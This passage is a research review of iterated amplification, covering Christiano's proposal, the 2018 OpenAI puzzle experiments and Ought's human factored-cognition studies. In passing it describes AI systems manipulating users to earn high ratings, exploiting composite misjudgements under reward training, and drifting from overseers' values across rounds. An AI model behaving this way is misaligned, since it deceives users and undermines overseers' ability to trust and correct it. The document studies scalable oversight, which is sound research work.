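# Has iterated amplification been tested? The experimental evidence

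## What iterated amplification is and what an experiment would have to show

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training an AI system on tasks that people can't do or evaluate themselves. A person splits such a task into smaller questions, copies of the AI answer them, the person combines the answers, and the AI trains on the result. The next round repeats this with the improved AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea in blog posts, mostly from 2015 to 2018. In 2018, while at OpenAI, he and two colleagues published a first machine-learning version. Many writers call the method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

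A machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. A program can supply one for Go by counting the score, and a person can supply one for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is concerned with tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or running the security of a large computer network, where no single person can do the work or take in enough of it to grade someone else's. Long-run results eventually provide a signal, but new data on whether a transit system thrives might arrive with a ten-year delay. So developers tend to use a proxy they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimises hard for the proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

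Imitating a human expert avoids the bad proxy, but it limits the AI to roughly the expert's level. Christiano proposed keeping imitation, which he expected to be comparatively safe, and giving the AI something better than an unaided expert to imitate. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describe the target as tasks that people can neither solve directly nor construct a suitable reward function for. If people could do either, the task would already have an ordinary training signal.

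### One round, step by step

The notation comes from the 2018 paper. H is the overseer, the person (or program or other model) who splits questions and combines answers. X is the model being trained. Amplify^H(X) is the composite of H and several copies of X working together on one question.

Christiano and his co-authors use the example of a city choosing between two designs for its public transit system. To judge which is better, H asks one copy of X to say which design would be more useful, another to compare the total costs, and a third to search both designs for risks. H then combines the three answers into a final answer. This takes value judgements as well as arithmetic, because H has to decide how to weigh one benefit against another and what kinds of risk the city should accept.

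That is the amplification step. In the distillation step the trainers give X the question Q by itself and train it to produce A directly, with no helpers and no subquestions. The new X then replaces the old one inside the composite. Writing Xₙ for the model after n rounds:

Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify^H(Xₙ))

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions a person could answer alone. X learns to answer those. H can then use X for easy subquestions and so answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. The transit question can eventually be answered this way because each subquestion splits further. Total cost divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and estimating construction cost starts with finding comparable projects and seeing how this one differs.

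Iterated amplification might go far because each round could multiply the number of people whose combined work the model can match. Suppose H asks ten subquestions every time and training reproduces every answer perfectly. X₁ then matches one person, X₂ matches a person with ten helpers, and X₆ matches a hierarchy of 111,111 people, although H never deals with more than one question and ten answers at a time. Christiano and colleagues hope to get a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The hierarchy exists only during training. The finished model answers in one go, and may well use a very different method from the decomposition that trained it.

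Nothing in this loop measures whether A is correct. Expert iteration, the approach behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, has nearly the same loop, but its search optimizes for an outside objective, winning the game. Nobody has such an objective for transit designs. The standard for a better design exists only in how H splits the question and combines the answers, and X is supposed to learn that standard while it learns the skill.

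The distillation step comes in two versions. X can imitate the composite's answers, as it did in the 2018 experiments, or the trainers can derive a reward from the composite and train X to maximise it. Christiano and his co-authors suspected that many important applications would need the second version. It adds a danger that imitation doesn't have, because it rewards X for finding answers that the composite rates highly by mistake.

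### HCH and factored cognition

If every round worked perfectly and the rounds never stopped, X would approach an ideal that Christiano described in 2016 under the name HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH's answer to a question is the answer a person would give if they could ask HCH further questions. The definition is recursive, so the person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody can run HCH, but it describes what the training aims at. It also limits what the training can achieve, because a model that perfectly imitates HCH will fail wherever HCH fails, however good the machine learning.

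It is far from obvious that HCH would work well. One of Christiano's own hard cases is writing a textbook on general relativity with workers who each have a single day and have never learned calculus. Quite possibly nobody could understand the theory within a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many workers, who must still write correct individual sentences though no single worker understands the theory.

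Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done by many workers who each see only a small part of the problem. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that set out to test it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question. If the question is about spontaneously broken supersymmetry and you have never studied the field, you will probably fail. But in the thought experiment you can also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive at once. Each copy has 100 copies of its own, and so on. The open question is which tasks become possible as levels are added, and which never do.

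This can be studied without any machine learning, by using people in place of the copies. Ought also had a practical reason to study it. The only concrete way it knew to get training data on deliberation was to record people thinking in explicit steps within narrow contexts, which assumes that thinking can be broken into such steps.

Versions of the proposal differ in how much each person can read at once. In the easier version, the overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day and reads whatever seems relevant. Christiano also worked on a much stricter version, in which each worker sees only a few words at a time, because he worried that a long input could contain a manipulative argument that corrupts one worker and then spreads to the others. A success with workers who read whole pages would therefore be little evidence that the strict version works, although a failure would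 be evidence against both.

### Five claims that experiments can test

The proposal as a whole is hard to test in one go, but it rests on claims that can be tested separately:

1. People can split real tasks into parts in a way that helps.
2. An overseer working with copies of the model does better than one copy alone.
3. The distillation step keeps most of that gain, so that rounds add up.
4. Errors do not grow with the depth of the decomposition or the number of rounds.
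5. The model keeps the overseer's aims.

Each experiment from 2018 onwards has to be checked against these five claims separately, because a study can support one without testing the other four.

In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the first claim is that a person given a piece of a task can identify clear, smaller components of it, and that a person can do the smallest pieces without help. To defend a computer network, for example, the overseer would ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest pieces would be questions such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. The intermediate steps are the difficult ones, because an intrusion might show only as a pattern across thousands of lines that each look harmless, and somebody would have to know which pattern to ask about.

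Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* lists this kind of failure among the obstacles that might defeat his approach. Important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and yet impossible to decompose safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a similar objection when he asked how agents who understand arithmetic would come to invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced technique for training neural networks. Christiano replied that the disagreement is empirical and that experiments might resolve it. Those experiments need people and real tasks, because an overseer program cannot settle the question if its author already knew how to split the problem.

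Christiano and colleagues call claim 2 the key assumption of the method, but they don't require the collaboration to be efficient. If ten copies of X together do 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from the composite. The copies can work one after another, which suits tasks that a human team could not do in parallel, and the overseer doesn't have to manage office politics or conflicting incentives. A test of the claim has to compare the composite with a single copy of X and with H alone, since a composite that only matches an unaided H has gained nothing from its helpers. It also helps to give the single copy as many attempts as the composite. Otherwise the gain may come entirely from the extra computation. Such a gain could still be used to train X, but it would not be evidence for factored cognition.

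A single round can show only that distillation works once. To show that gains accumulate over rounds, which is the part of claim 3 that makes the method iterated, an experiment has to put the trained model back into the composite and find that the composite improves again. If the composite is always 10 per cent better than its model on some scale and distillation keeps nine tenths of that gain, ten rounds multiply the model's quality by about 2.4, but if distillation keeps none of the gain, the model does not improve. Gains may also run out once the model's helpers no longer tell the overseer anything that the model would not have said by itself.

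Mistakes can build up within one tree of subquestions or from one round to the next, and claim 4 covers both. If an answer depends on 100 subanswers and each is right 99 per cent of the time, all of them are right only about 37 per cent of the time. This model is pessimistic, because an overseer can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If three copies each err 10 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases. But copies of one model share blind spots, so their errors are not independent. On a question where each copy errs 60 per cent of the time, the same vote raises the error rate to about 65 per cent. *Prize for probable problems* also includes the worry that amplification might amplify some kinds of error, or some harmful optimisation, beyond easy control. The natural test is to vary the depth of the tree and the number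 of rounds, and to check the results against an answer key, a set of correct answers that the experimenters hide from both the overseer and the training process.

The fifth claim is the reason the proposal belongs to AI safety, and it looks the hardest to test. In the transit case, it would mean that after many rounds X still weighs costs, risks and the needs of different riders as H would on seeing the full picture. An answer key for facts cannot test this. Yudkowsky objected that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole, because there might be no part that understands what the whole is doing. Christiano replied that his optimism rested on the absence of any pressure in the training towards bad aims, not on an inference from the parts to the whole. His argument therefore depends heavily on the distillation step, and a commenter on his post *AlphaGo Zero and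 capability amplification* (2017) called making that step safe the hardest challenge of the approach. Even small changes in the model's values or habits could accumulate as each round trains on the output of the last, a process known as drift.

### Why a more capable model is not enough

An experiment might confirm only claims 2 and 3. The composite would beat the model, training would transfer the gain to the model, and after several rounds the model would score far above its starting point. This would show that the method can make models more capable. It would not settle whether the method is a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided.

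What an experiment can show depends heavily on where the training signal came from. If a program or a second model played H, the experiment can't show whether the model preserves human judgement, because no human judgement was involved. If the trainers used correct answers to decide which outputs to train on, the supervision came from those answers, which nobody has for the tasks the method was meant for.

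Even with a human overseer and a hidden answer key, a rising score shows improvement only on what the key covers. For example, X could forecast ridership and construction costs better after every round while the weight it gives to outlying districts drifts a little further from the weight H would give them. Only the forecasts can be checked, so every measurement improves. H would also find the drift harder to notice with each round, because the helpers H would ask to look for it are copies of the same model.

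## The 2018 OpenAI experiment on five algorithmic tasks

The first experiment on iterated amplification replaced the human overseer, H, with a short hand-written program. In its October 2018 announcement, OpenAI explained that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype, and that it wanted to postpone the complications of putting a real person in the training loop. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei therefore chose five puzzles with known, programmable solutions and trained a neural network on them as if those solutions were unknown. The program could split a question into smaller ones and combine the replies, but it could not answer a hard question by itself, and the network never saw the correct answer to one.

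It wasn't obvious that this would work, because X learns from answers that it helped to produce. Its training targets change whenever X changes, and there is no outside score to correct the process if it goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues wanted to show that such training can be stable and reasonably fast. They compared it with supervised learning, in which a network of the same kind trains on questions paired with correct answers.

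### The tasks

All five tasks have the same form. X receives a large context, such as a list of every edge in a graph, and answers questions about it. H receives only the question and the replies to its subquestions. This imitates a person in charge of a problem too big to read, such as a hundred-page design document. H gets facts about the context through what the paper calls primitive questions, which are small look-ups, such as whether an edge runs from one point to another. These always return the correct answer and don't go through X.

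| Task | What X sees | Typical question | How H splits it | Calls to H in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule that sends each of 64 items to another item | Where does x end up after k steps? | Ask about half the steps, twice over, and add one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | 64 variables, each either a constant or a function f of two earlier variables | What is the value of x? | Ask for the two variables in x's definition, then look up f | 6,000 |
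| Wildcard search | A function f that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | What is the sum of f over all strings that match `0**1**`? | Put 0 in place of the first star, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | A directed graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first vertex on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
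| Union find | A set of separate trees with 64 vertices in all and one labelled vertex in each tree | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Ask for a vertex on the way to the label, then ask for that vertex's label | 20,000 |

Applying one of these splitting rules all the way down, as an ordinary recursive program, would be inefficient. For example, a wildcard pattern of six stars turns into 64 separate look-ups. X has to learn to answer the original question without working through the tree of sub-questions.

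The rule for shortest paths is more complicated than the table suggests. To find the first vertex on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by taking a random neighbour of x. H checks whether the candidates are neighbours of x. If both are, it asks X about distances and keeps the one closer to y. If neither is, it picks a random neighbour. Early in training X's suggestions are mostly useless, so H mostly returns random neighbours. Later the comparison turns a decent guess into a slightly better one. This is arguably the most realistic of the five rules, because H only has to improve somewhat on X's answer rather than build one out of smaller solved problems.

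### One question worked through

Permutation powering is the easiest task to follow by hand. A permutation σ sends each of 64 items to some item, and no two items go to the same place. The question σ¹³(x) asks where x ends up after 13 applications of σ. H uses two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, the second rule applies. Suppose x is item 5. H asks X where item 5 ends up after six steps, and X answers 22. H asks where item 22 ends up after six steps, and X answers 9. H then looks up σ(9), which is a primitive question, and gets 40. The composite's answer is 40, and X will train on the pair "13 steps from item 5" and "40". H does hardly any arithmetic, because the experimenters wrote the number of steps in binary. In binary, 13 is 1101 and 6 is 110, so H only has to drop the last digit, ask twice, and take one more step if the dropped digit was a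 1.

X answers both six-step questions directly. H doesn't split them further, because each training pass uses only one level of decomposition. If X can't yet answer six-step questions, the composite's answer to the 13-step question is worthless, so X has to learn those first. Learning them depends in turn on three-step questions, which H can answer with look-ups alone.

The accuracy at one depth limits the accuracy at the next. The powers fall into five bands: 2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. For any power above 3, the composite needs two correct answers from the band below. If the first answer is wrong, the second question starts from the wrong item, and H can't detect the error. Suppose X is right 99 per cent of the time in the lowest band, errors are independent, and X copies the composite perfectly. Then accuracy falls to about 98, 96, 92 and 85 per cent in the four higher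 bands. If accuracy in the lowest band were 99.9 per cent, it would still be above 98 per cent in the highest.

Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy for each band over the course of training, and the curves have this staggered shape. The composite soon reaches almost perfect accuracy on squares and cubes, where it doesn't need X's answers. X's accuracy then rises too, but stays a little below that of the composite it is imitating. The composite's accuracy in the next band is slightly below X's accuracy in the band before, and so on up to the powers between 32 and 63. An early mistake doesn't have to last, because X keeps training in all the bands at once. When X gets better at cubes, the composite gives better answers about sixth powers, and X can unlearn the errors it learned from the earlier answers.

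### The training procedure

The description of the method in rounds (amplify, distil, repeat) is a simplification of what the experiment did. Four processes ran side by side:

1. H and the current X answer sampled questions together. The system stores a transcript of each case, with the original question, every subquestion and reply, and the final answer.
2. A second network, H', trains on those transcripts to predict what H does, meaning which subquestion comes next and which final answer H gives.
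3. H' takes H's place and answers a much larger number of questions together with X. The system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains by supervised learning on these stored pairs.

H' reduces the overseer's workload. If H were a person, consulting H for every training example would be impractical, but a network that has learned how H splits questions can keep producing examples. H' should need much less data than X because it learns only to take single steps, not to solve whole problems. Like H, it doesn't see the full context. It has to keep learning throughout the run because the replies it must respond to change as X improves. For example, in the shortest-path task, H returns a question mark when X names a first vertex that isn't adjacent to the start. An H' trained only on early transcripts would have seen few good replies.

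The helpers inside the composite were a running average of X over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training, rather than the current X. This technique is called Polyak averaging. Without it, a bad update to X would immediately spoil the answers that X trains on next. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a network also learns from its own estimates, has a similar safeguard. Early trials suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it did not slow learning much. A full run took 100,000 to 200,000 batches, long enough for the helpers to be replaced a hundred times or more, although this happened gradually rather than in separate rounds.

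The puzzles also grew during training. Each task has a size N, such as the number of items in the permutation, which starts at 8 and can go up to 64. Whenever X matched at least 85 per cent of the composite's stored answers, the system increased N. From then on, half of the training examples had the new size and the rest were smaller. X's accuracy dropped at each increase and then recovered. Because the threshold measured agreement with the composite, the schedule didn't reveal the true answers to X. Supervised learning also needed a curriculum to learn these tasks in reasonable time, so the schedule didn't give X an advantage in the comparison.

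The experimenters had to choose the mix of questions carefully because X can only help with the kinds of subquestions it has been trained on. If they had drawn the number of steps evenly from 2 to 63, just over half of all questions would have fallen in the highest of the five bands, and only about 3 per cent would have been squares or cubes, which all the other questions depend on. Instead, they gave each band an equal share. This was easy because they knew every possible subquestion. Christiano and colleagues point out that for a realistic task, the designer would start with the questions people care about and then have to build a distribution that also covers whatever subquestions the overseer might ask.

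### Results

X learned all five tasks, with at worst what the paper calls a modest slowdown in training steps compared with supervised learning. X was tested on new examples, a third of them at size 64, a third at size 8, and the rest spread between those sizes. OpenAI's stated goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it, and the experiment met that goal.

The computation per question roughly doubled. To produce one training answer, the system called X and H' between 3 and 10 times. It then trained on each answer about 10 times before discarding it, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. The runs didn't take longer, because a second machine generated the data in parallel.

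Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition program, depending on the task, which is at least 400 times fewer. If H were a person who took a minute over each call, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours. Ten million labels at the same pace would take one person more than 80 working years. X still got at least as much practice as in ordinary training, on an enormous number of questions. The method reduced only what the overseer had to supply.

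It is hard to say how much of that saving would carry over to a real task. In general, taking one step with help is never harder than solving the whole problem without help, so it should take fewer examples to learn. But 7,000 calls is a lot for a rule that fits on two lines. H' began with no knowledge, and a network that already understood written instructions would presumably need far fewer. The rules for a real task would be much longer and vaguer, though. Christiano and colleagues expected such a task to need many more calls, and thought that imitating H might take a high-quality language model.

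### What the puzzles made easy

The paper acknowledges several simplifications: a program replaced the human, every task had an answer that a computer could work out, and X learned only by imitation. On the first, it says that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". It adds that they also don't show whether a network could learn the messy decompositions that real tasks would require.

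Evans and colleagues, proposing follow-up projects in 2019, noted two further simplifications. The 2018 experimenters trained a separate network for each task, so no network had to handle more than one kind of problem. Each problem also broke into smaller problems of the same kind; for example, a path question led to other path questions. Even a school mathematics problem can break into problems of different kinds. Evans and colleagues give the example of finding the slope of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2. One helper rewrites f as 3x³ + x² − 2x, another differentiates that to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and a third substitutes x = 1 and gets 9. These steps take three different skills, and somebody has to work out the order in which to use them.

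The tasks also suited the distillation step. For each one, supervised learning had already shown that a network of this design could learn to give the answers in a single pass. There was therefore little doubt that X could represent the skill, and the open question was whether X could learn it from the composite. Other tasks may not be learnable in a single pass. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplying large integers. The splitting rules are simple (8 × 17 is 8 × 10 plus 8 × 7), and a model that applies them at every step gets the exact product. Yet a small network can't learn to multiply large integers in one step even if it trains on correct products, so it is very unlikely to learn from its own attempts. A tree of subquestions can also grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and no model can be expected to compress every such tree into one call. Evans and colleagues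 suggest training with a reward instead of imitation, or keeping the slower composite available and using it when the fast model is likely to fail.

The experiment also depended on known answers in a smaller way. The researchers chose the learning rate and some other network settings through early experiments with supervised learning, which used the correct answers. Such experiments would be impossible on a task that nobody can label, though this probably matters little for puzzles like these.

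### How far it supports the five claims

Of the five claims that the proposal rests on, the study gives the most evidence on the third, that distillation keeps the gain and that gains add up over rounds. Neither H alone nor the untrained X could compute high powers of a permutation. X could reach correct answers only by learning several stages, each well enough to support the next, and it did so. Errors could have fed back into the training and ruined it, and the early trials with averaging suggest that stability took some attention. The result is therefore real evidence that a network can improve step by step on targets it helped to make, but it applies to small networks on tasks where distillation was known to be possible.

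The composite also beat a single copy of X throughout the permutation runs, as the second claim requires. This was almost guaranteed, because the splitting rules for permutations are exact and the helpers only get questions easier than the original. The composite is right whenever its helpers are. The researchers didn't give a single copy extra attempts for comparison, but on these tasks it would hardly have mattered, since a copy that hasn't learned 13th powers won't find one by guessing several times. The paper has no data on whether people can coordinate copies of a model on a question with no exact rule. The researchers only observe that human organisations often outperform individuals.

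The results are mildly encouraging on the fourth claim, which concerns errors. Mistakes did pass from one depth to the next, as the permutation curves show, but they didn't overwhelm the training. The conditions were favorable, though, because look-ups never failed and H never made a mistake. The only sources of error were X and the imperfect imitation by H', and in some tasks H could catch an inconsistent reply and return a question mark. A human overseer will sometimes ask the wrong subquestion or misjudge the replies, and the study didn't vary how often that happens.

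As the researchers said, the experiment did not test the first claim, that people can split real tasks usefully. It barely tested the fifth, that the model keeps the overseer's aims. X arguably did learn an aim from H. In the wildcard task, for example, nobody told X that the goal was a sum, but it learned to produce sums because H always added the two replies. This is a real but limited example of a standard passing from overseer to model through decomposition alone. But a sum is either right or wrong, so the tasks could not show whether X would keep an aim that depends on judgment, such as a transit planner's sense of how much a quiet outlying district should count.

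### Replications and extensions

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment. The original code became public with a warning that it wasn't meant for reproducing the results, and it needed outside work before it would run. It was then used in one small informal project to test what happens when the overseer makes mistakes, which is the obvious gap in the evidence on the fourth claim. In the first tests, with a tiny model on easy tasks, the trained X was more reliable than the faulty composite it had learned from. This is plausible for random mistakes, because a network that sees many examples tends to learn the usual answer and ignore the occasional wrong one. Training would not correct a mistake that the overseer makes every time, because the wrong answer would then be the usual one. The project was meant to go on to training by reward, but it stopped in 2020 with little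 beyond those first tests, and its results are weak evidence.

In July 2019 Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that implemented the method. They sketched three extensions: school mathematics, learning from the step-by-step records of running computer programs, and models that spend more computation on harder questions. They wanted a single model to handle many kinds of decomposition and to use amplification after training as well, calling on copies of itself for hard questions. They said they were not working on any of the three extensions and hoped to find collaborators.

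Their plan for the mathematics project also shows how far the 2018 setup was from using people. They recommended starting with decompositions written by an algorithm, as in the original experiment, and adding human ones later. They doubted that people's usual problem-solving would give the most useful decompositions, so researchers would first have to find out which kinds help and then train experts to write them. At that point, the only work with human participants was preliminary experiments at Ought and OpenAI, in which people took the place of the models.

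## Ought's experiments with human participants, 2018 to 2020

The 2018 puzzles could not show whether people can split real tasks into useful parts, because a program split the puzzles using ready-made rules. Ought, the non-profit that gave factored cognition its name, tried to find out by using people in every role. Some participants asked questions and others answered them, and no model was trained on the results.

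Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) says the team experimented with people because machine learning systems weren't yet advanced enough for open-ended reasoning. The results still bear on iterated amplification, because even a model that perfectly imitated a group of participants would share the group's failures. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which calls for more research of this kind, names Ought's project as earlier work that mixed AI safety with social science.

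To learn anything about splitting tasks, the experimenters had to limit either the time each participant had or the amount of text each could read. A participant who could read the whole task and had plenty of time would simply do it alone.

### Ten minutes each: the relay

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber, a contractor for Ought, had programmers solve problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes and then handed a shared document of notes and a code editor to the next player. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematics puzzles that usually require a short program. One of them is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The website checks answers automatically, so it was clear whether a relay had succeeded. The organisers thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such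 a problem.

In its December update, Ought (2018) reported that 98 people had signed up. They spent about 47 hours in total on 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four. The organisers later gave slightly higher figures of 103 players and 48 hours, with the same four solutions.

Four out of 40 is not clearly a failure, because many of the relays probably stopped before anyone could reasonably have expected a solution. Each problem got an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes of work, and a single player might have needed that long without any handovers. Only 25 of the problems had five or more attempts.

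The individual relays are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, three players built on each other's work and reached the answer quickly. On A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001. The longest relay had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress but failed, probably because one line of code mishandled the first digit of each number. No player fixed the mistake because each had only ten minutes, which was too short to understand a large program and also search it for errors.

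One player later described opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, which is the kind of subtask factored cognition needs. But an earlier player had to understand the problem well enough to see that a prime test would help, and then write this down instead of continuing with the solution. According to Ought, people needed several attempts to learn to leave the problem in a better state for the next player rather than make as much progress as they could themselves.

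The organisers concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone on this kind of problem, and nobody rigorously compared the two. Some participants couldn't have solved the problems even with unlimited time, so it was hard to tell whether a relay failed because of the splitting or because of the players. Goldhaber also thought the choice of problems or the software might be to blame. The relay tested how well strangers hand over unfinished work, but it was only a loose test of decomposition, because every player could see the original problem and nothing forced anyone to split it.

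### Trees of questions

Ought ran a stricter experiment in late 2018 with a web app called Mosaic. Each participant saw one question at a time and could either answer it or write subquestions, which went to other participants, who could split them again. Ought held seven one-hour sessions over two months, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. In most sessions they had 90 seconds per question or subquestion.

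A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. Since the sessions lasted only an hour, the participants solved just a few of the questions they attempted. Ought's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, confirmed that the participants at this stage already knew the research background, so they can't have misunderstood the purpose.

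Ought found in these sessions that a time limit forces people to split their work but also makes them frantic. Later experiments instead limited the text each person could read and write to a few hundred characters. To save time, Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with the full background and no limits, who directly answered the subquestions that could obviously be split further. The other participants could then concentrate on the places where splitting might fail.

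The team's tentative view was that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". They were confident that the group could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the sessions had probably not yet reached the hard core of the problem. These impressions came from about 50 hours of participants' time, and Ought described the experiments as exploratory and not intended to provide substantial evidence either way.

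### From splitting the work to splitting its evaluation

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers, which it called factored generation, to asking them to compare answers, which it called factored evaluation. In factored generation, a participant might have to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, the participant would decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question. In both cases, participants could pass parts of the job to others.

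Ought had four reasons for the change. First, if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, rebuilding that ability out of small steps wastes effort. Second, checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as in Sudoku. Third, any interesting task seemed to need an enormous tree of subquestions, and the remedies Ought considered (oracles for the easy parts, adversaries who choose the hard parts) were already close to evaluation. Fourth, a person's split-up work gives a model a demonstration to copy but provides no measure of how bad an imperfect copy is, whereas a comparison between two answers can serve as a reward.

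This last point connects the experiments to the version of distillation that trains by reward, which depends on whether people who each see only part of the task can recognise a good answer, even if none of them could have written it.

The first evaluation experiments were games about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it. One gave an honest answer, and the other gave a wrong answer meant to sound plausible. The judge could ask them up to six questions. The experts could argue however they liked, but the system prevented them from misquoting the review. Each question also produced two competing answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. This continued until a judge decided without asking any questions.

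These trees also grew large. If every judge used all six questions, three levels would produce 258 subquestions. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people, and the top-level question still had no answer. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single branch to explore and accepted each other's answers everywhere else.

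Ought hoped that participants would discover good questioning strategies through play, but they mostly found tricks specific to the game's rules or to the style of Pitchfork reviews. A more general strategy was to ask both experts which procedure the judge should use to decide between them, and then to follow it. Another was to have each expert set out a complete argument in a standard format before anyone checked it. None of the strategies seemed good enough alone, and Ought wrote in its 2019 update that it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably.

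Ought also tried, on a small scale, to use GPT-2, an early language model, to split questions automatically. The team trained it on human decompositions of questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh, and its steps matched the human ones 15 per cent of the time. For the experiments with people, Ought decided to devise the strategies itself and begin with much smaller trees.

### Judging claims about film reviews

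*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought published in January 2020, reports the most carefully measured of these experiments. An expert read a review from the website of the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. An example is "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

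Ought prepared each argument, which it called a claim tree, in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the tree had subclaims between the claim and the quotations. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and said how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with all its subclaims, and said how likely it was to be true if the subclaims were.

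No judge saw the review or, at depth 2, the rest of the tree. At least four people judged each step by giving a probability. Ought summarised the probabilities for each step with a chosen percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent is 17.5 per cent. A step counted as valid if its summary figure was above a chosen threshold, and Ought rejected the claim if any step in the tree was not valid.

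This rule makes it difficult for a false claim to pass, because the judges have to miss every bad step. But it also makes it harder for a true claim to pass. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. If each sound step has an independent 90 per cent chance of approval, a true claim with four steps passes only 66 per cent of the time. Ought accepted this drawback because it cared most about not approving false claims.

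The team analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. For each depth it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted as many true claims as possible while at least 80 per cent of the accepted claims were true. These are the results:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
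| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Share of accepted claims that were true | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that were right) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, the number of trees before Ought excluded two that had too few judgments.)

Always answering "false" would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Depth 2 did clearly better, with 34 right verdicts out of 49 instead of 25. A split as lopsided as ten true claims and one false one would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tries if Ought had fixed the settings in advance, but the team chose them after seeing the data, from thousands of possible combinations. The depth-0 column gives a rough idea of how much choosing settings this way can inflate accuracy. Those judges had nothing to go on, and their median answer was 50 per cent for true and false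 claims alike, yet their fitted accuracy was 0.55.

The result also changes a lot with the settings. At depth 2, Ought lists three examples:

- With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29 per cent, accuracy was 0.67.
- With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, it was 0.59.
- With the median and a threshold of 75 per cent, it was 0.55.

The best settings used the 1st percentile of judgments, which in practice meant the lowest one. Each depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments, so a claim passed only if practically nobody gave any of its steps a very low probability. This odd rule worked because judges tended to believe what they read. Even for false claims, their average answer was usually above 50 per cent, and only the most sceptical judge's answer indicated that the claim was false. Ought also hadn't controlled how many people judged each step, and under this rule each additional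 judge gave a tree another chance to fail.

The important comparison for factored cognition is between depth 1 and depth 2, because depth 1 has only one step and nothing is split among judges until depth 2. The advantage of depth 1 over depth 0 shows only that people judge a claim better with quotations than without. At depth 2, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1, but Ought says that its results don't show whether the two depths differ. Judges of the top step at depth 2 could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1. At most, the experiment suggests that splitting an argument among people who each see one step did no obvious harm, and it gives no real evidence that splitting helped.

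### How the judges went wrong

To study the errors, the team used the middle setting listed above, which produced 9 false positives (false claims that passed) and 12 false negatives (true claims that failed). These counts give an accuracy of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 that Ought lists for that setting.

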